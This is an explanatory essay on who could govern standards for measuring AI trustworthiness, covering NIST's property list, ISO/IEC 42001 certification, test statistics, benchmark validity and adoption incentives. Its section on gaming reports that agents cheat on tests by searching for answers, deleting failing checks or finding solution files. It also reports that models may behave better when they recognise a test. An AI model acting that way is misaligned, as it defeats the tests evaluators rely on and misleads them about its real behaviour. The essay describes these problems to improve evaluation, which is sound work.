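# Who would govern standards for measuring AI trustworthiness, and how such standards could emerge

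## What a standard for measuring AI trustworthiness is, and what it means to govern one

A standard for measuring AI trustworthiness would be an agreed document that specifies which property of an AI system to test, how to test it, and what result is good enough. Makers of electrical equipment have used such documents for decades. AI has parts of one: lists of desirable properties, many benchmarks, a few narrow test standards, and an international standard for how firms manage their AI work. No single standard yet covers an AI system as a whole, and nobody has settled who would write one, who would keep it current, and who would impose consequences for a bad result.

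### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not they have good reason to. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system has the properties that would justify relying on it. People can trust a system more or less than is justified. For example, they may rely on a chatbot that invents legal citations or refuse to use one that rarely makes mistakes.

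A standard for measuring AI trustworthiness is meant to measure whether AI deserves trust, which is different from how much people trust it. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) refers to trustworthiness when it says that power grids and similar systems will depend on AI "being worthy of trust". Surveys measure trust. In a 2025 Pew poll, 59% of the American public and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites the poll as a symptom of the gap in its title. These percentages describe the respondents, and they might not change even if every AI product on the market became twice as reliable overnight.

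Sheh and Stanley work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency behind a widely used list of the properties involved. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, has seven entries:

- valid and reliable: the system does the job intended, and keeps doing it under the expected conditions;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
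- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from them;
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs;
- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how it reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's data and identity;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats the first property as the base for the others, and considers a system only as trustworthy as its weakest property. Improving one property can also weaken another. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy, and lower accuracy can make decisions less fair to some groups.

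NIST's list contains no numbers. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, without settling whose, and accepts that analysis can reveal a trade-off without resolving it. The list itself is also open to dispute. NIST is revising the framework, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues would also ask for evidence, in high-stakes uses, that a system benefits people as well as not harming them.

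### From a property to a standard

Privacy is one property such a standard could measure. For example, a chatbot that answers customers' questions for an electricity company and can look up their accounts might disclose one customer's data to another.

A *metric* is the quantity to measure. Here it could be the share of conversations in which the chatbot reveals personal data about anyone except the customer it is serving. Someone has to decide whether to count conversations or messages. Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 conversations of ten messages each, and 20 of those conversations contain one disclosing message. The rate is 0.2% per conversation but 0.02% per message, and a vendor that is free to choose will report the smaller figure. Someone also has to decide whether the last four digits of a phone number count as personal data.

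A *test method* is the procedure used to measure a metric. It specifies who writes the test conversations, whether the testers try to trick the chatbot, which records the chatbot can reach, and who judges the transcripts. Two honest laboratories using different methods could report very different rates for the same chatbot on the same metric, because a chatbot may reveal a lot to a patient fraudster even if it reveals nothing to polite customers.

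A *threshold* is the result that counts as good enough, such as one disclosing conversation in 10,000. Threshold and method constrain each other, because a low threshold can only be checked with a large sample. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no disclosures in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at one in 10,000, that chance drops to 5% only when $n$ reaches about 30,000. So a laboratory that runs 1,000 conversations and sees no disclosures has shown very little about whether the chatbot meets this threshold, and a document that sets the threshold without a sample size is incomplete.

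A *measurement standard* is an agreed document that specifies the property to be measured, the test method and how to report the result. It may also set a threshold (a pass mark). Buyers can compare chatbots without a threshold, but having one also lets them reject those that fall short. Agreeing on a standard does not guarantee construct validity, the researchers' term for whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure. For example, testers who only chat with a chatbot would not discover that customers' data could leak through its stored logs.

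Agreement separates a standard from one firm's test plan. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defines standards as commonly agreed ways of doing something. It traces most of them to standards development organisations, where companies, and often academics and civil society groups, negotiate a text. A few, called *de facto standards*, become the norm through use, without negotiation or adoption by a formal body or law. The paper's example is CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that most developers of advanced AI models came to depend on.

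A principle such as "AI should respect privacy" is far from being a standard in this sense. For Mueller and Yoo, the point of a standard is to turn such principles into measures that someone can check objectively. They also warn that the term can confuse lawyers, who use "standard" for open-ended tests like reasonable care and "rule" for precise ones like a speed limit. A technical standard is much closer to what lawyers call a rule.

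### Standards for systems and standards for organisations

The chatbot example concerns only what the system does. A *management-system standard* concerns how an organisation runs its processes, such as who is responsible for risk, what staff write down, and how often managers review it. These two kinds are also called outcome standards and process standards. Papakonstantinou and colleagues divide the first kind further. They reserve "outcome" for real-world effects, such as fewer customers suffering fraud, and call a laboratory measurement, such as a disclosure rate, an "output". The broad division is enough for most purposes, but a good laboratory result does not guarantee a good result in use.

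Most international effort has so far gone into the organisational side. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have issued dozens of AI standards through a joint committee since 2017, and Mueller and Yoo find that these mainly cover management, basic concepts and terminology. Measurement standards exist for narrow tasks, such as one that the engineers' association IEEE published in 2023 for testing the robustness of image-recognition services.

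The joint committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, whatever its size or type. National bodies republish the text, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical edition. Under clause 6.1.1, the organisation sets its own criteria for which AI risks are acceptable, and under clause 9.1 it determines what to measure, how and when. Under the guidance on testing, it should write down evaluation criteria, which can include acceptable error rates, and then evaluate the system against them.

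One example in that guidance concerns the F1 score, a common measure for systems that sort cases into categories. F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged cases that deserved a flag) with recall $R$ (the share of deserving cases that the system flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A separate ISO/IEC document describes the metric. The organisation decides whether F1 suits its system, and then what F1 value the system should reach.

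Suppose the electricity company tolerates disclosure in one conversation in 100,000, and a rival tolerates it in one in 100. Both write the figure down, test against it, keep the records and have managers review them. An auditor can fault either company for skipping a test or losing a record. But ISO/IEC 42001 contains no maximum rate that the auditor could use to fault the rival's tolerance, so unless a law or a contract sets one, both companies can hold the same certificate. If the rival's chatbot misses even its own target, the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists the system's performance requirements among the things the company should "reconsider or manage".

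Certifiers mark this boundary in their rules. *Management System Standard Certification*, from the British certifier BSI, allows clients to put BSI's management-system mark on their websites, vehicles and business cards, but not on products.

The certificate still has some value, because it shows a buyer that somebody at the firm is in charge of AI risk, that the firm keeps records, and that it has a procedure for when things go wrong. There is also a decent reason to leave the numbers out of a text meant for everyone. Mueller and Yoo expect test standards to be highly specific to their use, since self-driving cars and medical diagnosis call for quite different tests.

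Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten governance instruments and rated ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" for assurance and for coverage of a system's life cycle, "partial" for measurement and "none" for impact. They advocate outcome-based certification, so they have a stake in the low impact score, but it seems about right as a guide to what a buyer can learn about impact from the certificate. Clause 6.1.4 does oblige a firm to assess what its AI could do to individuals and societies, but the firm designs that assessment itself and decides which outsiders see the result.

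### From standards body to buyer

Most buyers can't inspect a firm's processes or run 30,000 test conversations, so they rely on others to do it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) supplies the terms for this work. Testing means determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure. Auditing means gathering evidence and judging how far something meets stated requirements. An *assessor* is whoever does either.

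A firm that checks itself is a first party, a customer that checks its supplier is a second party, and a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user is a third party. Only a third party can issue a *certification*, which is a written statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. When a firm makes that statement about itself, it is a *declaration*. *Accreditation* is official recognition that an assessor is competent to certify and does so impartially and consistently.

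The joint committee writes ISO/IEC 42001, and a certifier such as BSI audits firms against it. An accreditor such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks the certifier, and a buyer or regulator then relies on the firm's certificate. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists two further standards that certifiers must meet, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management-system certifiers in general and ISO/IEC 42006 for those that deal with AI. To prevent conflicts of interest, ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certifier from selling its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. The Indian accreditor NABCB reproduces this rule in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026).

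Accreditors also check certifiers by observing their audits, and in September 2025 UKAS was doing this in Britain, the United States, China and India. In November 2025, UKAS granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI (2025), nearly two years after the standard came out. By March 2026, a Dutch accreditor and a North American one had also approved BSI (2026).

An accreditor also needs a source of authority. In Europe, that source is the state. The members of European Accreditation are national bodies that their governments officially recognize, and they have agreed to recognize each other's work. Elsewhere, according to ISO/IEC, an accreditor's authority may come from contracts or from the market's acceptance of it.

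In the chatbot example, the accreditor vouches for the certifier, and the certifier vouches for the electricity company's management system. A buyer can believe both and still not know how often the chatbot discloses data, because nobody in the chain had to measure it to an agreed standard. Better auditors would not fix this, because the standard they audit against doesn't require that measurement.

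The British government's plans face the same gap. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AI assurance as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate trustworthiness, and counts more than 524 companies in the UK market for it. One option it gives is for the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) to accredit these companies. According to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, the main drawback of this option is that technical standards are too few and too narrow in scope to support accreditation.

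### Five powers over a standard

To govern a standard is to hold some power over it. There are five such powers, the *governing functions*:

1. writing the standard, which includes choosing the property, the method and any threshold;
2. revising it as technology and evidence change;
3. choosing the assessors;
4. setting the consequences of a good or bad result;
5. hearing complaints, whether from a firm that failed or from someone whom a certified product harmed.

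Mueller and Yoo see who should decide the content of detailed AI specifications as one of the few open questions about them. That question mostly concerns the first two functions. Other bodies can perform the remaining three, as they do in older fields such as electrical product safety.

In American workplaces, many kinds of electrical equipment need approval from a recognised testing laboratory. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the federal agency in charge of this system. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, private organisations such as ASTM publish the test standards and their revisions. OSHA does not write the standards, but it decides which ones are appropriate.

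Choosing the assessors takes two steps. First, OSHA recognises private laboratories, generally after an on-site assessment and always after a period for public comment. It then audits them regularly, and they must apply for renewal every five years. Second, the manufacturer picks one of these laboratories and asks it for a quotation.

OSHA has authority only over employers, so they bear the consequences. It can penalise a factory for using an unapproved machine, but it cannot require the machine's maker to have it certified. Makers still go to the laboratories because their customers are employers who need the mark. Local governments mostly decide how far their own codes accept a laboratory's certificate. To gain recognition, a laboratory must have effective procedures for handling complaints.

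So a private publisher, a federal agency, a laboratory, a manufacturer and a town council each hold some of the power over electrical safety standards, and no single body governs them. The division is different for ISO/IEC 42001, where the joint committee writes and revises the text and accreditors approve the certifiers. A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, but because the standard is voluntary, any other consequences depend largely on buyers.

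The larger difference is in the first function. A manufacturer of electrical equipment must meet the technical requirements in the test standard. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the audited firm sets the equivalent figures itself, so it has much of the power to write the standard it must meet.

### Four routes

A measurement standard for AI could form by four routes, and each would tend to put the five functions in different hands.

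- **Regulation:** a legislature or agency gives a standard force in law, as the European Union does with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.
- **Control by large AI firms:** the companies that build the leading systems also build the tests, and everyone else adopts those tests until they are the de facto standard.
- **Insurance and tradeable instruments:** insurers tie cover or premiums to a measured result, or investors trade bonds, credits or rated securities whose value depends on one.
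- **Demand after major failures:** an accident or scandal leads the public, buyers or politicians to insist on a test that nobody had been willing to impose before.

These are simplified types, and real systems can combine them. OSHA already enforces privately written standards with government penalties. An AI standard could begin as one company's internal benchmark, spread because insurers ask for the score, and become law only after something has gone badly wrong.

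## Whether trustworthiness can be measured well enough to standardise

Regulators, insurers and buyers who used a measurement standard would all be acting on test results that somebody else produced. That is sensible only if the test meets five conditions.

- It has construct validity, so it measures the property in its name.
- It is repeatable. The same laboratory gets about the same result when it tests the same system again.
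- It is comparable, meaning that a different laboratory following the same document gets about that result too.
- It resists gaming, so a firm can't raise the score without improving the property.
- It is relevant to the system people use, with its prompts, tools and updates, as well as to the model inside it.

Tests of AI systems currently fall short on all five. The shortfall is small enough that a usable standard looks feasible now for a narrow task under fixed conditions, but not for a system's trustworthiness as a whole. Laboratories could fix much of the poor repeatability with money and discipline, but repeating a test does not show whether it is the right test.

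### Construct validity

τ-bench is a benchmark for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools as well as answering questions. It puts the agent in the role of a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and change bookings. Of its original 50 airline tasks, 24 turned out to contain errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared agents' results on the full set with their results on the 26 sound tasks. Accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks. So was calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. Nearly half of an established test had been measuring something else.

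A test can have a correct answer key and still measure the wrong thing. AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union warn that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Best Practice*, July 2026). A hiring tool's fairness is hard for a machine to score, so evaluators may turn to multiple-choice questions about fairness, which are easy to score. A model can answer all of them correctly and still rank candidates unfairly.

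That gap between knowing and doing affects most of the properties on NIST's list. Capability tests measure what a model can do. Whether a chatbot discloses a customer's data depends mostly on what it tends to do, which evaluators measure with propensity evaluations. Evaluators have more experience with capability tests, so the best-developed methods measure what matters less for trustworthiness.

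Evaluators can also miss the property by measuring something next to it. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, has published a technical report with 18 metrics for the quality of data used in AI. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, describes four groups of metrics:

- basic quality, such as completeness, accuracy and the absence of duplicates;
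- usability, which covers availability, documentation and how current the data are;
- fairness between groups of people;
- privacy.

The report applies the metrics to two public datasets. Sensor readings from aircraft engines did well, but a US census dataset did not. The census data marks about 31% of men but only 11% of women as high earners, which the report treats as a warning sign of bias. The combination of age, race, sex and country also singled out some individuals, and sensitive details were stored in plain text.

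ETSI's metrics come with formulas and a free tool, so two laboratories should get the same numbers from the same file. This makes them more reproducible than most AI tests. But they rate only the dataset, and a chatbot whose training data passed every check can still give one customer's address to another. The census result is also open to argument, even as a judgement of the data alone. The earnings gap may accurately reflect an unequal labour market, in which case the dataset does well on accuracy and badly on fairness for the same reason.

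### Gaming, and models that recognise a test

Once a benchmark becomes influential, developers optimise for it, and scores begin to reflect familiarity with its format. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) compares this to coaching and teaching to the test in human examinations. It adds that a model can learn the manner of a good answer without the substance, for instance by writing "I may be wrong" while its confidence is still badly calibrated.

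Benchmark scores can be inflated without anyone intending it. If the questions are on the internet, a model may have seen them in training. Agents also find shortcuts during the test. The Network lists searching for the answers online, deleting the checks that a program fails, and finding solution files left in the test environment. It recommends cutting internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the environment, and scanning transcripts for cheating.

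Keeping the questions secret helps against contamination, but everyone then has to trust whoever holds them. Outsiders could find the errors in τ-bench because they could read the tasks. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian member of the Network argues for maximum transparency about methods while withholding dangerous material and details that would spoil a test. That seems sensible, but someone still has to keep the withheld material and check it for mistakes, and no firm can effectively contest a result without some access to it.

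A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when cues in the input suggest a test. A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias this causes. Suppose the electricity company's chatbot discloses personal data in one in 100 conversations with real customers, but in only one in 10,000 when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, a laboratory that ran three million conversations would get a precise estimate of about 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the laboratory would measure about 0.11%, a ninth of the true rate.

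The Network advises evaluators to report when a model writes that it thinks it is being tested, and to discuss what this means for the result. A model may also recognise a test without writing so, and how to quantify this is still an open research question. A pass mark for honesty or privacy therefore depends on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in ordinary use, which nobody can yet check well. Evaluators can make the test look more like ordinary use and compare test results with incidents after release, but neither method measures how much the model's behaviour shifted during the test.

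### Repeatability and comparability

An AI model can give different answers to the same question. Most models have a temperature setting that controls how much deliberate randomness goes into the output, but even at zero some variation remains because of how servers batch and process requests. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with temperature at zero where the model allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often solved it in some runs but not others.

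One measure of outcome consistency scores each task as $(2s-1)^2$, where $s$ is the share of successful runs, and averages the scores across tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 on it, while four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. A benchmark that runs each task only once can't distinguish these cases.

Moving the test to another laboratory adds more variation. Two cloud providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, because one compresses it to save memory or allows it less text to work with. Laboratories may also choose different prompts or a different level of "reasoning effort", which is how much computation the model does before it answers. If another AI model grades the answers, the choice of grader also affects the results. A standard could specify all these settings, which would mostly require careful drafting.

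The Network says that every model should be scored the same way, but it is less strict about prompts, because a wording that suits one model can make another look incapable. Identical prompts look fair but may favour the developer whose model happens to suit them. Tailored prompts give each model its best chance, but they make the result depend on the evaluator's skill and effort. The right choice depends on what the test is for, and a standard would have to specify which to use.

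A laboratory also needs to run enough tests to tell systems apart. Suppose one system fails in 2% of cases and another in 3%. With 500 tests each, the laboratory would expect 10 failures from the first and 15 from the second. The standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, as large as the difference, so 500 tests each are too few to distinguish the two systems.

The usual approximation for the number of independent tests per system is

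$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the systems are equally good. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the laboratory detects a real difference of this size four times in five. With 2% and 3%, $n$ is about 3,800. With 500 tests, the power is only about 17%.

Comparing two systems takes more tests when both rarely fail. If their failure rates are 0.2% and 0.3%, the better system still has a third fewer failures, but the laboratory needs about 39,000 tests of each to detect the difference. Running both systems on the same items can reduce this number if they tend to fail on the same ones. Repeating one item five times provides less information than testing five different items.

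Existing benchmarks are far smaller. Rabanser and colleagues had 26 sound tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files. With 26 tasks, each one changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. The Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping only 20–30% of a benchmark for the final result and using most of the rest to adjust prompts and settings. Under that rule, 3,800 final items would require a benchmark of 13,000 to 19,000, though the Network relaxes the proportions for large sets.

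A laboratory also has to state what its figure measures. NIST's publication AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, ExecutiveGov reports. Buyers usually want the general figure, which is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample.

This arithmetic favours coarse standards. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 10% one takes fewer than 200 tests per system, which most laboratories could afford to run. Test results could therefore be precise enough for a standard with a few wide grades, but they would usually be too imprecise for a league table that ranks systems to the first decimal place.

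### From the model to the system in use

The electricity company's customers use a system that combines a model with the company's instructions, access to account records, and filters on inputs and outputs. Two companies can build very different chatbots on the same model. The Singaporean member of the Network has published advice on testing whole systems, which UK AISI summarises as identifying the relevant risks, building a realistic environment and representative data, and measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it. Testing a whole system this way makes the test more relevant to one company but less comparable with other companies' tests.

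A system also changes after the test. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it on new data every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations become useless. Clinicians want a full new assessment, while the provider insists that it is the same system.

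Ferrario answers that a system remains the same only while its function, trustworthiness requirements and overall level of trustworthiness stay the same, with some room for changes foreseen in its documentation. By that test the hospital has a new system. The rule is clear, but applying it means measuring again after each significant update, and many AI products change often. A test result is therefore more like a dated inspection than a permanent rating, and a standard would need to specify which changes cancel it. If the provider made that decision, it would have much of the power over the consequences of a result.

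### What measurement bodies have produced

Public bodies have published a good deal about how to test AI in 2026. Almost none of it says what result is good enough.

The International Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it changed its focus to measurement. Its July document is the closest thing to an agreed international method. It recommends practical steps: defining what the test is for, inspecting the questions, keeping full logs, reporting uncertainty and reading transcripts. But it covers only automated tests of models, mainly of their capabilities, using existing benchmarks. It leaves out agents, which members plan to turn to next, as well as propensity evaluations, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. The privacy test for the chatbot would fall outside its scope for at least two reasons.

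The Network built on NIST's draft AI 800-2, released in January. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Adoption of the draft is voluntary, and it was open for comment until the end of March. Princeton researchers submitted their findings on agent reliability in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

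The NIST centre behind that draft, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The probable reason is President Trump's September 2026 executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Despite the new name, the centre's work covers existing AI systems. Its tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include helping industry develop voluntary standards and leading tests of commercial systems for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The list does not mention fairness.

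NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISSI's latest draft, is open for comment until February 2027. Uplift is how much a system improves what a person can do, compared with working without it.

Another part of NIST has begun to run tests itself, under the AI Technology Evaluation programme that NIST (2026) set out in July. Organisations supply hidden datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment. This deals with contamination directly and puts a neutral party in charge of the questions. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and it aims for hundreds of tests. The first three involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). They measure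 competence at particular jobs, so they bear on one item in NIST's list of trustworthiness properties, "valid and reliable", and provide little evidence about the rest.

NIST is also moving in the opposite direction. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's August draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework (test, evaluation, verification and validation), which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments in place of one-size-fits-all tests. Tailored tests are more relevant to each system, but they leave the choice of test to the organisation that uses it. That same freedom makes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hard for a buyer to interpret. It is hard to see how a single document could fully deliver the benefits of both NIST's closed tests and its tailored ones.

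### An attempt to score agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues have gone further than these bodies towards actual numbers for one property. Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and car safety, they split an agent's reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics between them:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs produce the same outcome by similar steps and at similar cost;
- robustness, or how much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions;
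- predictability, or whether the agent's confidence indicates when it will succeed;
- safety, or how often the agent breaks a rule and how badly.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and GAIA. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

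The paper's measurement work is serious, and it shows how many judgments go into a score. An agent that fails every task in every run gets a perfect 1 for outcome consistency. The researchers intend this because they want to measure reliability separately from ability, but a buyer who read "consistency: 1.0" on a label might well misunderstand it. Agents also score higher on consistency when they take the same steps each time, which is useful for auditing, though the researchers accept that it may not suit creative work.

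Their overall score is a plain average of three dimensions:

$$\mathcal R=\tfrac13(\mathcal R_{\text{Con}}+\mathcal R_{\text{Pred}}+\mathcal R_{\text{Rob}})$$

They leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. They report it separately, as one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. But that formula also averages, so an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A hospital or bank would not regard those two agents as equally safe.

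The paper has other limits, most of which it states: it uses only two benchmarks, runs each with a single software set-up, and relies on an AI model to judge safety. Readers of an earlier version also found a mistake in the consistency calculation, which has since been corrected. Researchers can make such a correction in a new draft, but if laws and contracts had already depended on the old formula, somebody would have needed the authority to change it and to decide what happened to the results it had produced.

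### One score or a profile

Anyone who combines several results into one number has to choose weights. A laboratory that rates two systems from 0 to 100 on robustness, fairness and privacy, for example, has to decide how much each rating counts towards the overall score.

| System | Robustness | Fairness | Privacy | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
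| A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 78 | 72 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 75 | 75.5 | 78.5 |

Under the first set of weights, A scores $0.5\times90+0.3\times60+0.2\times75=78$ and wins. Under the second, B wins by a larger margin. The measurements are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the weights determines which one wins. Because A leads by 20 points on robustness and trails by 25 on fairness, it comes first only if robustness gets more than 1.25 times the weight of fairness.

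B wins by 76.7 to 75 under equal weights, even though equal weights look neutral. B also wins under NIST's principle that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest property, because its lowest score is 70 and A's is 60. The scales matter as much as the weights. If the laboratory had used a fairness scale that put the systems 12 points apart instead of 25, A would have won under equal weights.

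There is still a decent case for a single score. Ferrario wants one "trustworthiness level" for each system because it lets people monitor a complicated product over time without raising an alarm whenever one component dips slightly. Busy buyers need a result they can use easily, and an insurer has to set one premium. Buyers who receive seven separate results will weigh them against each other anyway, perhaps carelessly, or will look only at the one the vendor advertises.

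A single score lets strength in one property offset weakness in another. It also benefits whoever chooses what goes into it. Ferrario describes a vendor selling two equally accurate facial-recognition systems to airports. One is faster, so it scores higher on the vendor's own index of "operational adequacy", and the vendor charges more for it. The authorities reply that the extra speed has no value when passengers are standing in a queue.

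Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin favour a profile of separate measures, which might show that one model is more accurate than another but worse calibrated and easier to talk into a false claim. They work at a company, Evolutionairy AI, and are proposing their own profile, so they are not neutral, but others have made similar choices. NIST's evaluation programme plans to publish a score and its uncertainty for each dataset and task. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall figure but advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter for their application.

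A profile still requires a value judgment. If a standard sets a minimum score for each property, a minimum of 65 on fairness rejects A and a minimum of 75 on robustness rejects B, so the choice of minimums determines which system passes, as the choice of weights did before. But minimums are easier to debate, because people can judge how many privacy disclosures are tolerable by looking at the harm disclosures do, while there is no comparable evidence on whether fairness deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.5.

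A profile of separate results suits a measurement standard better than a single score, because anyone can combine the results into a score using their own weights, but nobody can recover the results from the score alone. An insurer that needs one number can write its own weights into its policies, and a hospital can apply different weights to the same test results.

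## Why organisations adopt standards, and whether adoption changes what they do

Even a well-designed test does little until firms submit their systems to it and let others see the results. Where no law compels them, firms have three general reasons to adopt a standard. They benefit from using the same standard as others (coordination), they want to stand out from worse competitors (signalling), or a customer or government insists (pressure). The reason matters because a firm that only wants to satisfy a customer's purchasing form will look for the cheapest way to do so, which may not involve changing its product.

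### Coordination

An appliance maker whose plug doesn't fit the sockets in people's homes loses customers at once, so it has a strong reason to copy the plug that others use. Economists call this a network effect: a standard becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. Suppose that converting to a new file format costs a firm $5,000 and saves it $100 for each business partner that already uses the format. The firm gains by converting only if it has more than 50 such partners. A good format can therefore fail for lack of early users, but even a mediocre one will keep spreading without enforcement once firms have more than 50 partners using it.

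Quality standards lack most of this pull. A plug is most useful when everybody has it, but a chatbot works no better because a rival's has passed the same test, and its maker would probably prefer that the rival had failed. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* describes ISO 14001, the ISO standard for environmental management systems, as a club whose members share a reputation. New members help at first because they spread the cost of building that reputation, but if every firm joined, membership would no longer distinguish one from another.

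Cheating is also easier with a quality standard than with a compatibility standard. Plugs need little policing because one that departs from the standard won't fit the socket. But a firm that exaggerates how carefully it manages AI risk may get away with it for years, so a quality certificate is worth little unless a competent assessor has checked the firm.

Like a plug standard, a measurement standard for AI would become more useful as more organisations adopted it. A buyer can learn much more from a disclosure rate of 0.2% if ten other vendors have published rates measured in the same way. But most of that benefit goes to buyers, and the vendor with the worst rate loses by taking part, so good performers would publish first. Buyers might then treat a missing rate as a bad sign, which would push the next-best vendors to publish, and then those below them. This works only if buyers know that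 the test exists and that a vendor with no published rate could have taken it.

### The market for lemons

Signalling matters because buyers often can't see quality for themselves. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI has become what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons" (used cars with hidden faults). When good and bad products are marketed the same way, buyers can't tell them apart and discount every seller's claims equally, so a firm that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing can't charge more for its product.

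Suppose a trustworthy chatbot is worth $100,000 to a buyer and costs $80,000 to supply, while an untrustworthy one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. If half the chatbots on sale are trustworthy and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $70,000. Trustworthy vendors would lose at least $10,000 on every sale, so they leave the market, even though a price between $80,000 and $100,000 would benefit both them and their buyers. Buyers then pay no more than $40,000 for the chatbots that remain. If more than two-thirds of the chatbots were trustworthy, the average value would exceed $80,000 and trustworthy vendors could stay.

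Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that publishing more information can hurt the firm that does it. A developer that documents its system's weaknesses shows regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it where those weaknesses are, while a rival that discloses nothing avoids that risk. Buyers also have little reason to believe claims that nobody has checked.

Their figures on investors come from a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and the survey measures what investors believe about themselves. To show that this is a market for lemons, someone would have to find that more trustworthy systems fail to earn higher prices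 or sales.

The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper in July 2026, promotes certification and so has a reason to find that buyers can't judge products without a certificate. The lemons argument is still plausible, but it is strongest for rare and hidden failures, which also take the most tests to measure. A company that buys a chatbot will soon notice if it is slow or often gives wrong answers, but probably won't notice if one conversation in 10,000 discloses another customer's data.

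### When a certificate separates good firms from bad

A certificate can solve the lemons problem if getting it costs an untrustworthy firm more than a trustworthy one. It often will, because a firm that already tests its systems and keeps records has less to do before an audit.

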